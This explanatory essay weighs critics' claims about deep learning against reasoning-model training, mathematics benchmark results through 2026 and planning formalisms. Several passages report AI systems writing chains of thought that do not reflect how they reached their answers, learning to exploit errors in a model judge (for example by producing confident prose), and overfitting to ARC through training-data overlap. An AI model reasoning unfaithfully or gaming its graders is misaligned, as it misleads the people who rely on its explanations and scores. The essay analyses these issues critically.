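# The components critics say deep learning lacks, and what had supplied them by the end of 2026

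## What LeCun, Marcus and Chollet say is missing

Deep learning is the method behind most of today's prominent AI systems. Engineers set up a neural network, a mathematical function with up to billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and a training procedure changes the weights until the network's outputs are close to what the engineers want. Large language models (LLMs), which power ChatGPT and its rivals, are made by applying this method to text.

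Three researchers are especially well known for arguing that deep learning lacks something. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and spent 12 years as chief AI scientist at Meta. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist who has written about the weaknesses of neural networks since the 1990s. François Chollet is the engineer who wrote Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks. Their complaints overlap a good deal, but they propose different remedies, so a result that answers one critic may not answer another.

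### LeCun's four abilities

At an event in London, according to OODA Loop's *Meta’s AI chief*, LeCun named four things that humans and animals can do and current AI systems can't: reason, plan, remember persistently and understand the physical world. In the slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) gave nearly the same list but specified hierarchical planning.

For LeCun, understanding the physical world means having a world model, a representation of how an environment works that can be used to predict what an action will do. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a teenager who has never driven on snow but knows that it is slippery, and so doesn't need to skid to learn to slow down. Persistent memory means keeping what the system has encountered, and the Harvard slides call for large associative memories, which return a whole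 item when given part of it. On reasoning, *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) criticizes most machine-learning systems for performing a constant number of computational steps between input and output, so that a hard question gets no more computation than an easy one. Hierarchical planning means working out how to reach a goal at several levels of detail. A cook making crêpes plans to mix the batter and then fry it, but works out the exact path of the ladle only while pouring, because the order of the steps is easy to predict an hour ahead and the hand movements are not.

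The four are not independent. *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence* (Currin, 2024) describes a 2024 lecture in which LeCun argued that predicting the outcome of a series of actions is what makes reasoning and planning possible. If he is right, a language model without a world model should be bad at both. A language model that carried out long plans reliably would be evidence against his view, unless it had a world model after all or software outside the model was doing the planning.

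His own design appeared in June 2022 in a position paper, "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence". It is a proposal, with six modules:

- The configurator sets up the other modules for the task at hand.
- The perception module estimates the current state of the world from sensor signals.
- The world model fills in what perception missed and predicts future states, including those that would follow from a proposed series of actions.
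- The cost module computes a single number, the system's "discomfort". Designers hard-wire one part of it, the intrinsic cost. The other part, the critic, learns to predict what the intrinsic cost will be later on.
- The actor proposes series of actions and looks for the one with the lowest predicted cost.
- The short-term memory keeps track of current and predicted states and their costs.

The actor proposes actions, the world model predicts where they lead, and the cost module scores the result. The actor adjusts its proposal until the predicted cost is low, carries out only the first action, and then repeats the cycle. This lets the system discard a bad action without trying it. Dawid and LeCun liken the process to model-predictive control, a standard engineering technique, except that here the system learns the predictive model from data. In 2022 Meta AI conceded that it had not yet defined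 how to train the critic, build the configurator or use the short-term memory. Memory, one of the four abilities, was therefore among the less finished parts of LeCun's own alternative.

Developers already patch some of these gaps. For memory, they attach a retrieval system, which searches a store of documents and pastes what it finds into the model's input. For vision, they train a separate system and connect it to the language model. LeCun regards such additions as stopgaps because the core model still works by predicting the next word. At Columbia he described the approach as "kind of a hack".

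LeCun makes the claim about language models in a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker one, from a May 2025 interview partly transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, is that scaling up LLMs alone won't produce human-level AI. The stronger one, from London, is that on the way to human-level intelligence an LLM is "an off-ramp, a distraction, a dead end". If training methods and surrounding software that go beyond scaling succeeded, they would count against only the stronger claim. LeCun has not softened his position since. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports him arguing in July 2026 that LLMs are useful but won't lead to real intelligence. By then he had left Meta and raised a reported $1 billion for AMI, a company that builds world models.

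### Marcus: symbols, knowledge, reasoning, cognitive models

Marcus (2018) made ten complaints in *Deep Learning*. Deep learning needs too much data, and what it learns transfers badly to altered situations. It has no natural way to represent nested structure, such as a clause inside a sentence. It struggles with inferences that go beyond the text in front of it, its workings are opaque, and engineers can't easily give it knowledge they already have. It can't inherently tell causes from correlations, it assumes the world is stable, its answers can't be fully trusted, and it is hard to engineer with.

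Marcus sees many of these as versions of one problem, which he demonstrated with a small experiment in 1997. He trained simple three-layer networks to copy their input, f(x) = x, with the numbers written in binary and only even numbers in the training set. The networks copied some even numbers they had never seen but failed on every odd number, for example returning 14 for 15. Even numbers always end in 0 in binary, so the output unit for the last digit had never had to produce a 1, and it kept producing 0. Adding units and layers didn't help. Marcus holds that neural networks are good at interpolation (filling in between known examples) but poor at extrapolation (going beyond the region those examples cover).

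A person or an ordinary computer program has no such trouble, because both can use variables. The rule y = x + 2 holds for any number x, including numbers that never came up before. Marcus calls the use of such rules symbol manipulation. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) makes four demands, the first of which is a hybrid architecture that joins symbol manipulation to deep learning. The others are large-scale knowledge (some of it abstract and causal), reasoning, and cognitive models. A cognitive model, in his sense, is an accumulating record of particular things, their properties, and what happened to them when. His example of a system without one is GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019. Given a text about clothes dropped off at the dry cleaner's and not yet collected, and asked where the clothes were, it answered that they were at "my mom's house". It correctly answered with a place,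 but it had not kept track of the clothes.

Marcus's evidence is old by the standards of the field. Results from three-layer networks and mistakes by GPT-2 don't show that later models have the same problems. But his argument is broader than these examples, and he has kept to it. In a later interview with Hoffmann, *‘Not on the Best Path’*, Marcus says that LLMs approximate the function of how humans use language, which is not the same as learning it.

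Marcus also acknowledges that the symbol manipulation he proposes does not explain learning by itself. His best example of machine reasoning is CYC, a long-running project in which engineers write common-sense knowledge in formal logic. CYC drew subtle inferences about the plot of *Romeo and Juliet*, but only after people had translated the play into logic by hand. He suggests that reasoning may be less of a bottleneck than getting the right information into a usable form.

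### Chollet: how fast a system learns something new

Chollet objects to what AI researchers measure. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that an engineer can make a system reach almost any level of skill at a given task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so the skill is little evidence of the system's intelligence. A person who plays chess well must have learned it with some general ability, since nobody is born knowing chess, but a chess program need not have any. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and he built a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to measure it. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second.

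*PotARCin* (2026), a study that uses ARC, takes Chollet's "skill acquisition" to cover only learning within a single puzzle, where the solver infers a rule from the examples it has just seen. Continual learning, which means getting better across a series of tasks without losing earlier knowledge, is a separate ability and is closer to LeCun's persistent memory. A system could excel at ARC without retaining anything from one puzzle to the next.

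### Where the lists overlap and where they conflict

| | LeCun | Marcus | Chollet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of the environment | Central; learned mostly by watching | Central; a record of things, properties and events | Not a separate demand |
| Reasoning | Search for the outcome with the lowest cost | Rules applied to variables | Search for a rule that fits the examples |
| Planning | Hierarchical, from goals down to movements | A likely trouble spot (2018) | Not a separate demand |
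| Memory | Large and persistent | Up-to-date records of individuals | Not a separate demand |
| Learning from little | Wanted: a teenager learns to drive in 20 hours | Wanted: infants pick up a pattern in two minutes | Central |
| Preferred machinery | Learned abstract prediction | Explicit symbols joined to neural networks | Programs searched for at the time of use |

All three want systems that learn from little experience. They differ in the last row. LeCun's objection to symbols is partly technical. Training calculates how a tiny change in each weight would change the error. This requires every step between input and output to be differentiable, meaning that small changes in the step's input produce small, measurable changes in its output. A step of logic yields only true or false. Dawid and LeCun note that this makes logical reasoning hard to combine with deep learning, and they propose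 treating reasoning as a search for the state that minimizes a cost function.

The 2022 position paper nevertheless ends by asking whether reasoning needs symbols. New Savanna's blog post *My main response to LeCun's position paper* (2022) answered that it does, because symbols serve as an index that lets a mind reach any part of what it knows. In Noema's *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, Marcus replied to an essay by LeCun and Jacob Browning that seemed to him to assume that a network which learns to manipulate symbols no longer counts as a hybrid. He objected that learning concerns how a system arises, not how it works. This distinction affects how to interpret much of the later evidence. If a language model learns from data to write out algebra and follow it, Marcus can cite the result as evidence for symbols and LeCun can cite it as evidence for learning.

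LeCun and Marcus also disagree about how much sensory input matters. LeCun attributes much of the problem to training on text, which can't describe everything that a child or a cat learns by looking and touching. Marcus doubts that broader input would fix the problem, and points out that blind children build rich internal models without seeing anything. He said that training systems to predict the next frame of a video, an approach he associated with LeCun in 2018, was useful but that the systems would still need masses of data and lack explicit variables.

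Chollet's position is somewhere between LeCun's and Marcus's. He is close to Marcus in that he wants systems to use programs, which are made of symbols. But the system doesn't have these programs before it gets a task. It searches for one that reproduces the worked examples, then runs it on the new case. By his definition of intelligence, a large store of rules written in advance would be another way to add skill without adding intelligence.

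### Weights, context window, harness

Developers make a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the network receives an enormous quantity of text and repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). Back-propagation works out how each weight contributed to the error, and the training procedure shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. No human needs to label the data, because the correct next token is already in the text. Post-training then adapts the pretrained model to particular uses. One important kind is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person, another model or an answer-checking program scores the attempt, and the training procedure changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

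After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed. Any other information the model uses has to be in its context window, which is the text it can take into account at one time, measured in tokens.

The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It gives the model input, carries out the model's actions (running a program, searching the web, moving a piece in a game) and controls what earlier information goes back into the model's input. Product names blur the distinction between model and harness, since an AI assistant always combines the two.

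### Three ways to supply a missing ability

Developers could add memory, for example, in three ways. They could train it into the weights by letting the weights keep changing as the system works. They could add it at run time, with a harness that saves the model's notes to a file and later puts them back in the context window. Or they could build a different kind of model that includes a memory store. They have the same options for planning: reinforcement learning on long tasks, an outside program that searches for plans or checks them, or an architecture like LeCun's, in which a world model and a cost module do the planning.

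Only the last would give LeCun what he is asking for. Marcus is easier to satisfy, since he already counts AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a hybrid because it combines neural networks with a search through a tree of possible moves. By that standard, a language model that writes a program and has the harness run it is also a hybrid. But Marcus told Hoffmann that combining networks with classical AI won't be enough to get systems that observe something and build a structured representation of how it works, so a hybrid would not necessarily meet the rest of his list.

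In practice developers mix the first two. They use reinforcement learning to train a model inside a harness, so that it gets better at using that harness, and the resulting skill depends partly on the model and partly on the harness. Testers can separate their contributions to a combined score only by changing one while keeping the other fixed.

### Three questions for every claim

The first question is whether the ability appears in tests at all, which is open to argument because the critics use loose terms. Some researchers say that game-playing networks contain an internal model of the game, since parts of their internal state track what is happening in it. Marcus rejects this in a footnote because such systems transfer poorly to new circumstances. His test for a cognitive model is therefore whether performance survives a change in the environment, which an experiment can settle.

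The conditions and cost of a result also matter. The conditions include the harness, the number of attempts, and any help from people. Cost can distinguish systems with similar scores. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of systems that attempt Chollet's puzzles, found that systems of similar accuracy differed in efficiency by more than a factor of a thousand. This difference is central for Chollet, who thinks a system that needs a vast amount of computation to reach its answers has shown less than one that needs little. For someone who only wants the answer, the difference affects only the price, which falls over time.

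The last question is whether the ability holds outside the domain of the test. Marcus cites as an example an experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang on SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about short passages. Jia and Liang added one irrelevant sentence to the passages, and average accuracy across 16 models fell from 75% to 36%. Those models date from 2017, but the method is still used. *PotARCin* uses the first version of ARC, on which reasoning models now score close to the maximum, and checks whether a rule a model inferred from the examples still works in closely related uses.

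## Reasoning: training models to work through a problem before answering

Language models learn from text full of arguments, proofs and worked examples. Critics say the models pick up mostly the form. A model that predicts the next word can write what reads like reasoning about problems similar to those in its training text, then fail when someone changes the problem. Marcus's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* treats this as the same failure to extrapolate that he demonstrated in small networks in the 1990s.

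Marcus also cites Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, who studied the chain of thought, the working text a model writes before answering. Kambhampati found that this text doesn't always match what the model actually does, and that it can look correct and still end in a wrong answer. This matters because, since 2024, developers have responded to the criticism mainly by training models to write long chains of thought.

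Writing out its working might help a language model because it lets the model do more computation on a question. LeCun complained that a network performs a fixed number of steps between input and output, however hard the question. That is true for one token, but a model that writes a thousand tokens of working runs the whole network a thousand times, and each run can use everything written so far. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the report on the 2025 contest for Chollet's puzzles, describes a puzzle that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens of reasoning. Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000 on the same puzzle. Models therefore don't always use the extra computation where the question needs it.

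### Training on answers that a program can check

A pretrained model can already write out its working if a user asks for it. Some attempts succeed and many don't. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers makes the successful ones more common:

1. Engineers collect problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with a numerical answer or programming tasks that come with tests.
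2. The model writes several complete attempts at one problem. It draws each token at random from its predicted probabilities, so the attempts differ.
3. The program marks each attempt, typically 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. It ignores the working.
4. The training procedure changes the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write the successful attempts and less likely to write the failed ones.
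5. The cycle repeats with other problems, many thousands of times.

The best-documented recipe for the fourth step is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024 and used for its reasoning model R1. GRPO gives each attempt a number called its advantage:

A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the attempt's mark, m is the average mark of all attempts at that problem, and s is the standard deviation of those marks, a measure of their spread. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The average is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.433. A correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

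For each attempt, the training procedure computes the change to the weights that would make that text more probable, and multiplies it by the advantage. Each correct attempt therefore has three times as much influence as each wrong one, in the opposite direction. GRPO also limits how much the model can change in one step, so that a few attempts can't distort everything else it has learned.

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every mark equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the weights don't change. Each success counts for more when successes are rare, and a single success among eight gets an advantage of +2.65. But the absolute values of the eight advantages then add up to only about 5.3, compared with 8 when four attempts succeed. The total signal is therefore strongest for problems the model solves about half the time. Because problems it never solves give no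 signal, the method can only strengthen reasoning that the model already produces occasionally, though improving on some problems may help it solve others that were previously out of reach.

The checker also doesn't evaluate how the model got its answer. An attempt that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning gets the same +1.73 as a sound argument. This is one way a model could come to produce a chain of thought that doesn't support its answer, as Kambhampati says happens.

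DeepSeek trained a variant called R1-Zero almost entirely with this method, skipping the usual stage of imitating solutions written by people. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students, its score rose during training from 15.6% to 71.0%, according to DeepSeek's report of January 2025. R1-Zero had no calculator or other software while it answered, so the gain came from changes to its weights.

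OpenAI, whose models set most of the mathematics records described below, gives less detail. Its *GPT-6 Astra* credits the company's September 2026 model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together, so outsiders can't tell from it how much of a gain comes from training on checkable answers.

### Hard problems with known answers

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch calls the most difficult group Tier 4. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported that in July 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest Tier 4 score, 6.3%, and most leading models scored zero.

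The scores then climbed quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives 13% for GPT-5 Pro, The Decoder reported 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a rounded score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra. The table in the same announcement has 97.6%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

Part of this rise comes from repairs to the benchmark. On 12 June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). GPT-5.5 scored roughly 35% on the old version and about 72.5% on the new one (Digital Applied, 2026), probably because the old answer key marked some correct answers as wrong. Astra's 97.6% should therefore be compared with 72.5%, and the 2025 scores were probably too low. But even if the errors had halved o4-mini's score, its true score would have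 been only about 13%.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4, with their solutions. If its models had learned the answers, they should do better on those 28 than on the 20 that Epoch withheld. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the others. With so few problems the gap isn't statistically significant, but it gives no sign of a leak. Astra would need its own version of this check. Epoch AI's *AI in math* offers some outside support for Astra's lead in mathematics, placing it at a record on Epoch's combined index of maths benchmarks, though behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering.

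### Problems nobody had solved

Unlike FrontierMath problems, which have known answers, research mathematics deals with questions nobody has answered, and mathematicians usually want a proof. Companies announced AI proofs of open problems throughout 2026, but they chose which ones to announce. The mathematician Terence Tao objected in a lecture that outsiders can't work out a success rate because they hear about the successes but not the failures.

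*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) addresses this with a fixed list of conjectures. They come from the many questions posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. From the 652 that were still open, Bloom chose 68 so interesting and difficult that a human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours, and works without human help or an internet connection. It must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language for writing proofs so that a program can check every step. A separate program then checks that the model has proved the exact statement on the list without adding assumptions.

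Astra solved 2 of the 68. One took 15 hours and $218, the other 16 hours and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra a larger budget and more attempts, under less uniform conditions. Over all attempts it solved 5 of the 68, at a total cost of more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. It tried 56 of the other 63 between two and five times each, and all 172 attempts failed. Of the five it solved, Astra succeeded on one in all six attempts and on another in all four, but on two others in only one of three attempts each.

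The oldest of the five dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any such set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that, for any fraction, some sets have a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

These results are good evidence against the view that the model only repeats arguments from its training text, because no proof of any of the 68 problems existed in August 2026. Bloom also compared Astra's repeated solutions and found, on a first look, three distinct arguments among its six solutions to one problem and three among its four solutions to another. But a problem can be open because everyone missed a small change to a known technique, and Adamczewski and Bloom say that experts will need time to judge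 how much in the proofs is new.

By 29 October 2026 the count had risen to 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tracks the list. Many of those solutions came from 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which OpenAI published on 6 October. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 groups of related results. The number of problems attempted is therefore roughly known this time, but OpenAI chose which results were significant enough to publish, and it did not publish the prompts.

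Some results in the release were checked much more thoroughly than others. Many of the proofs come with a Lean version, but about half of the results had not been fully verified when they appeared, according to a company representative's statement to Retraction Watch, reported in Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Less than a day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* attributes the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two others, and adds that the company revised 14 more. The independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings.

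Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) explains in a report on ten earlier results by Astra. OpenAI has been wrong in public before, in October 2025, when its vice president of science claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had found solutions that mathematicians had already published.

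OpenAI's most famous claim, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid motion, raises a different doubt. *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (24tv.ua, 2026) reports that two mathematicians who were working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, accuse the company of obtaining their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denies it. Who is right matters for judging whether the model can reason, and a Lean proof can't settle the dispute.

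The Erdős results that Epoch obtained itself are the strongest evidence, because an independent group ran the model under known conditions and a program checked every proof. The solutions on the same list from OpenAI's October release are weaker evidence of how often the model succeeds, even where Lean confirms the proof.

### Apple's puzzles

A model that solves hard problems may still fail easy ones. In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on four puzzles: the Tower of Hanoi, a game of jumping checkers, a river crossing and a block-stacking task. They avoided the usual mathematics benchmarks because the problems may have been in the models' training data. Researchers can make a puzzle larger without changing its rules, and can check every move with a simulator.

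In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Each extra disc roughly doubles the length of the solution, but the method stays the same.

Apple's team compared models that write long chains of thought with versions that don't. On the smallest puzzles, the chain of thought didn't help. On medium ones, the reasoning models were clearly better. Past a certain size, the accuracy of both fell to zero. Marcus highlights the Tower of Hanoi results for Anthropic's Claude, which got less than 80% right with seven discs and almost none with eight. Mirzadeh told him that the team had also given the model the solution algorithm, so that it only had to follow the steps, and that this hadn't helped.

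Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He later described it as a joke that had got out of hand and said it contained mistakes, but its main objections are easy to check. Apple asked for the full list of moves and allowed about 64,000 tokens. With 15 discs the solution has 32,767 moves, so even at two tokens a move the list doesn't fit. The river crossings with six or more pairs of passengers and a boat for three have no solution, yet Apple counted the models as failing them. Lawsen then asked several models for a program that prints the moves for 15 discs, and they wrote it without trouble.

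Both objections are correct, but they don't explain all the failures. Tower of Hanoi with eight discs takes 255 moves, which fit easily within the output limit. Apple also reported failures on a river crossing puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

Occasional slips don't fully explain the Hanoi result either. If the model had the same small chance of a mistake at every move, an 80% success rate over the 127 moves for seven discs would imply about 64% over the 255 moves for eight. But Claude's success rate was close to zero, so something else went wrong as the puzzle grew. The model may have stopped listing moves and tried to shorten the task.

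Marcus himself raises another weakness in Apple's argument, that many people also fail with eight discs. He answers that computers exist to do long, tedious calculations reliably, and that an artificial general intelligence that makes human mistakes in arithmetic isn't worth having. This is a fair demand to make of a product, but a weaker argument that the models don't reason, because few would say that a person who loses track at move 180 can't reason.

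Apple's study tested models from the first half of 2025, so it can't show how Astra performs. Two readers commented below Marcus's article that chatbots had solved the puzzle for them with eight and nine discs, but these were single tries without controls. The repeated Erdős attempts are better evidence of a 2026 model's reliability, and they show that the same model can solve a problem on one try and fail on the next two. However, they measure consistency on the same problem, while Marcus's criticism is about what happens when the problem changes.

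Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, cites a test that does change the problem. Timothy Duggan and colleagues compared robot controllers on a task with blocks. With three blocks, a controller that combines a neural network with symbolic planning succeeded 95% of the time, against 34% for the best purely neural one. With four blocks, which none of the controllers had trained on, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the neural ones failed completely. Marcus reads this as support for Apple. The result supports his general argument about networks outside their training range, but it is weak evidence about a model that spends hours on a chain of thought, because the neural controllers turn camera images into movements.

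### Does reasoning reach further than knowledge?

Chollet and colleagues accept that chain-of-thought training is an advance comparable in importance to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. But they see limits on where it works. In their view, current systems can reliably automate a field if the pretraining text covers it well enough and the task gives feedback that a program can verify. Human reasoning, they say, isn't tied to knowledge in this way.

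Chollet and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Deep Think an ARC puzzle as bare grids of numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours. In its chain of thought, the model called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta", which is the colour code ARC uses. Its training data evidently included a lot of ARC material. They infer that a model can now overfit to a benchmark without memorizing any test item, if the hidden puzzles are similar enough to the public ones. They can't say how much this raised the scores.

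The GRPO formula shows how this objection could hold. A model that never solves a type of problem gets no training signal from it, and it will hardly ever solve one if pretraining has taught it none of the relevant ideas. Mathematics is close to ideal for this kind of training because it has a huge written literature and answers that a program can check.

The Erdős results therefore don't refute the objection. Chollet and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that they expected AI to produce new scientific results in fields with enough coverage. But the Erdős results do show that "coverage" can't mean that the answer, or something very near it, is in the training text. Much of what people mean by reasoning in mathematics is knowing a field's techniques well enough to combine them into a proof that specialists had missed.

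The objection's weak point is that nobody has measured coverage independently of success, so one can attribute a model's success to coverage and its failure to a lack of it. The contrast with people is also less clear than it looks, since a person without years of training can't do anything with an Erdős problem either. The contrast is sharper for tasks that need almost no knowledge, which is why Chollet uses puzzles and, in ARC-AGI-3, small games without instructions.

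### Marcus's claim that symbols do the work

Marcus can accept these results because he also attributes the progress to the symbolic systems that developers now connect to models, such as code interpreters, search programs and proof checkers. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) count a language model with a code interpreter as neurosymbolic, the usual term for the hybrids that Marcus has long called for. They complain that developers don't always acknowledge this, so people credit the language model with reasoning powers that it doesn't have built in. In a May post, Marcus (2026) called the labs' use of harnesses and neurosymbolic tools "absolute vindication" of what he had argued for 30 years.

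Whether he is right depends partly on the definition of neurosymbolic AI. Belle and Marcus admit in a footnote that people dispute whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a dedicated logic solver, but they don't settle the question. De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining neurosymbolic AI*, use a stricter definition, in which a system must integrate neural learning with symbolic knowledge and logical reasoning in a principled way. A chatbot that can run Python hardly meets that standard. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) uses a broader definition that includes language models that use tools, but notes that these models choose tools inconsistently and that one reasoning error leads to the next.

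The factual part of the claim is easier to test, since one can look at what software a model had when it did well. A symbolic program can mark answers during training, the model can run code while it works on a problem, and a checker can examine the finished proof. The checker adds to the model's ability only if the model can use the verdict to try again.

The FrontierMath scores come from models that could run Python, so we can't tell how much of the result is due to the model and how much to the tool. In the Erdős test, Astra had Lean, Python and an algebra system, and could keep revising a proof until Lean accepted it. Marcus has a good case there. But R1-Zero improved greatly without using any tools while it answered. The International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students, provides a clearer comparison. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard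 with AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which combine language models with formal proof systems. In 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold, writing their proofs in ordinary language without such tools.

So the tools are not the whole explanation. Marcus could still count the chain of thought itself as symbol manipulation, and Chollet and colleagues come close to doing so when they call it a program in natural language. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) gives the opposing interpretation. Neural networks trained on data from symbolic systems can combine known parts in new ways and learn from few examples, abilities that researchers used to take as signs of symbols in the mind. On this view, symbolic systems describe the problem a mind or network must solve, and the network approximates the solution without containing symbols.

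Apple's puzzles suggest that a model should write the program and a code interpreter should run it. The models could write a correct program for the Tower of Hanoi but couldn't reliably carry out its steps themselves. Marcus concludes that language models are no substitute for ordinary algorithms, and he is right about long, exact procedures. Most developers would agree, which is why they give models an interpreter. But Belle and Marcus point out that in tests from 2023, models with access to mathematical software still struggled with word problems, because they lacked the common sense to turn the problem into the right calculation.

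### Answers that no program can check

Mathematics and programming are unusual in that answers can be checked easily and exactly. Chollet and colleagues think that collecting knowledge and building checkers for other fields will be expensive specialist work, and that how far automation spreads will largely depend on society's willingness to pay for that work.

Lean has already widened the range of mathematics problems that a program can mark. Before models could write formal proofs, a program could mark only problems that end in a number or some other checkable object. Now it can mark a proof of any theorem that someone can state in Lean. The remaining limits are practical. If a proof depends on a standard result that is missing from Lean's library, the model has to prove that result too, which can take more work than the argument itself.

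Some evidence suggests that the ability carries over to proofs that no program checks. First Proof, a project that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, uses problems that mathematicians had recently solved in their own research but never published. In its second round, the organizers had four AI systems write proofs in ordinary language, and expert referees marked the proofs without knowing who had written them. At least one proof passed for 7 of the 10 problems. But marking the 39 submissions took 30 referees, and training needs many thousands of marks.

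Developers can use another model as the judge instead. If that judge wrongly passes one of the six bad attempts in the earlier example, where two of eight were correct, the average mark rises to 0.375 and the same formula gives all three passing attempts +1.29. Training then encourages the bad attempt exactly as much as each of the two correct ones. If the judge makes the same kind of mistake every time, training will make the model better at producing what the judge wrongly rewards, such as confident prose.

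The papers withdrawn from OpenAI's October release contained a mistake that a full formal check would have caught. Mathematicians could find such mistakes in the others only by reading them. Citing an essay by the mathematician's colleague Melissa Lee, 24tv.ua reports that one mathematician tried to read a manuscript on a problem he knew well and found it so unclear that he would have rejected it at once as a journal referee. Lean doesn't assess clarity, so training a model against it doesn't reward clear writing.

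Adamczewski and Bloom point to the choice of what to prove, which is even harder to check automatically. Their benchmark tests whether a model can solve a problem, but Erdős was admired as much for the problems he posed. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who writes that finding the right statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder for him than proving it. No program can yet mark that choice as right or wrong, as it can with a proof.

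## Planning: from failed block puzzles to long tasks

Unlike a step in a proof, each action in a plan changes the situation in which the next one has to work, which is why LeCun ties planning to predicting the results of actions. Researchers had an exact test for one narrow kind of planning long before language models existed.

### States, actions and goals

Planning researchers describe a problem in three parts. The initial state lists the facts that are true at the start. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must be true before anyone can take it, and effects, the facts it adds or deletes. The goal lists the facts that should be true at the end. The standard notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), dates from 1998. It puts the actions in a domain file and the objects, initial state and goal in a problem file, so one domain file can serve thousands of problems.

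The usual toy domain is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks one at a time. This is its action for putting one block on another:

```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty)
               (not (holding ?x)) (not (clear ?y))))
```

The hand can put x on y if it holds x and nothing is on y. Afterwards x is on y, x has nothing on it and the hand is empty, while "holding x" and "y is clear" are no longer true. Suppose block C is on A, block B is beside them, and the goal is to have A on B. The hand can't pick up A until it has moved C, so the shortest plan has four actions: take C off A, put C down, pick up A, stack A on B.

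In symbols, if s is the set of facts that are true now, and s includes all the preconditions of an action, then taking the action produces

s′ = (s − D) ∪ E

where D is the set of facts the action deletes and E the set it adds. A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the last state includes the goal. A program can check this by working through the plan one action at a time. The checker that most researchers use for this is VAL.

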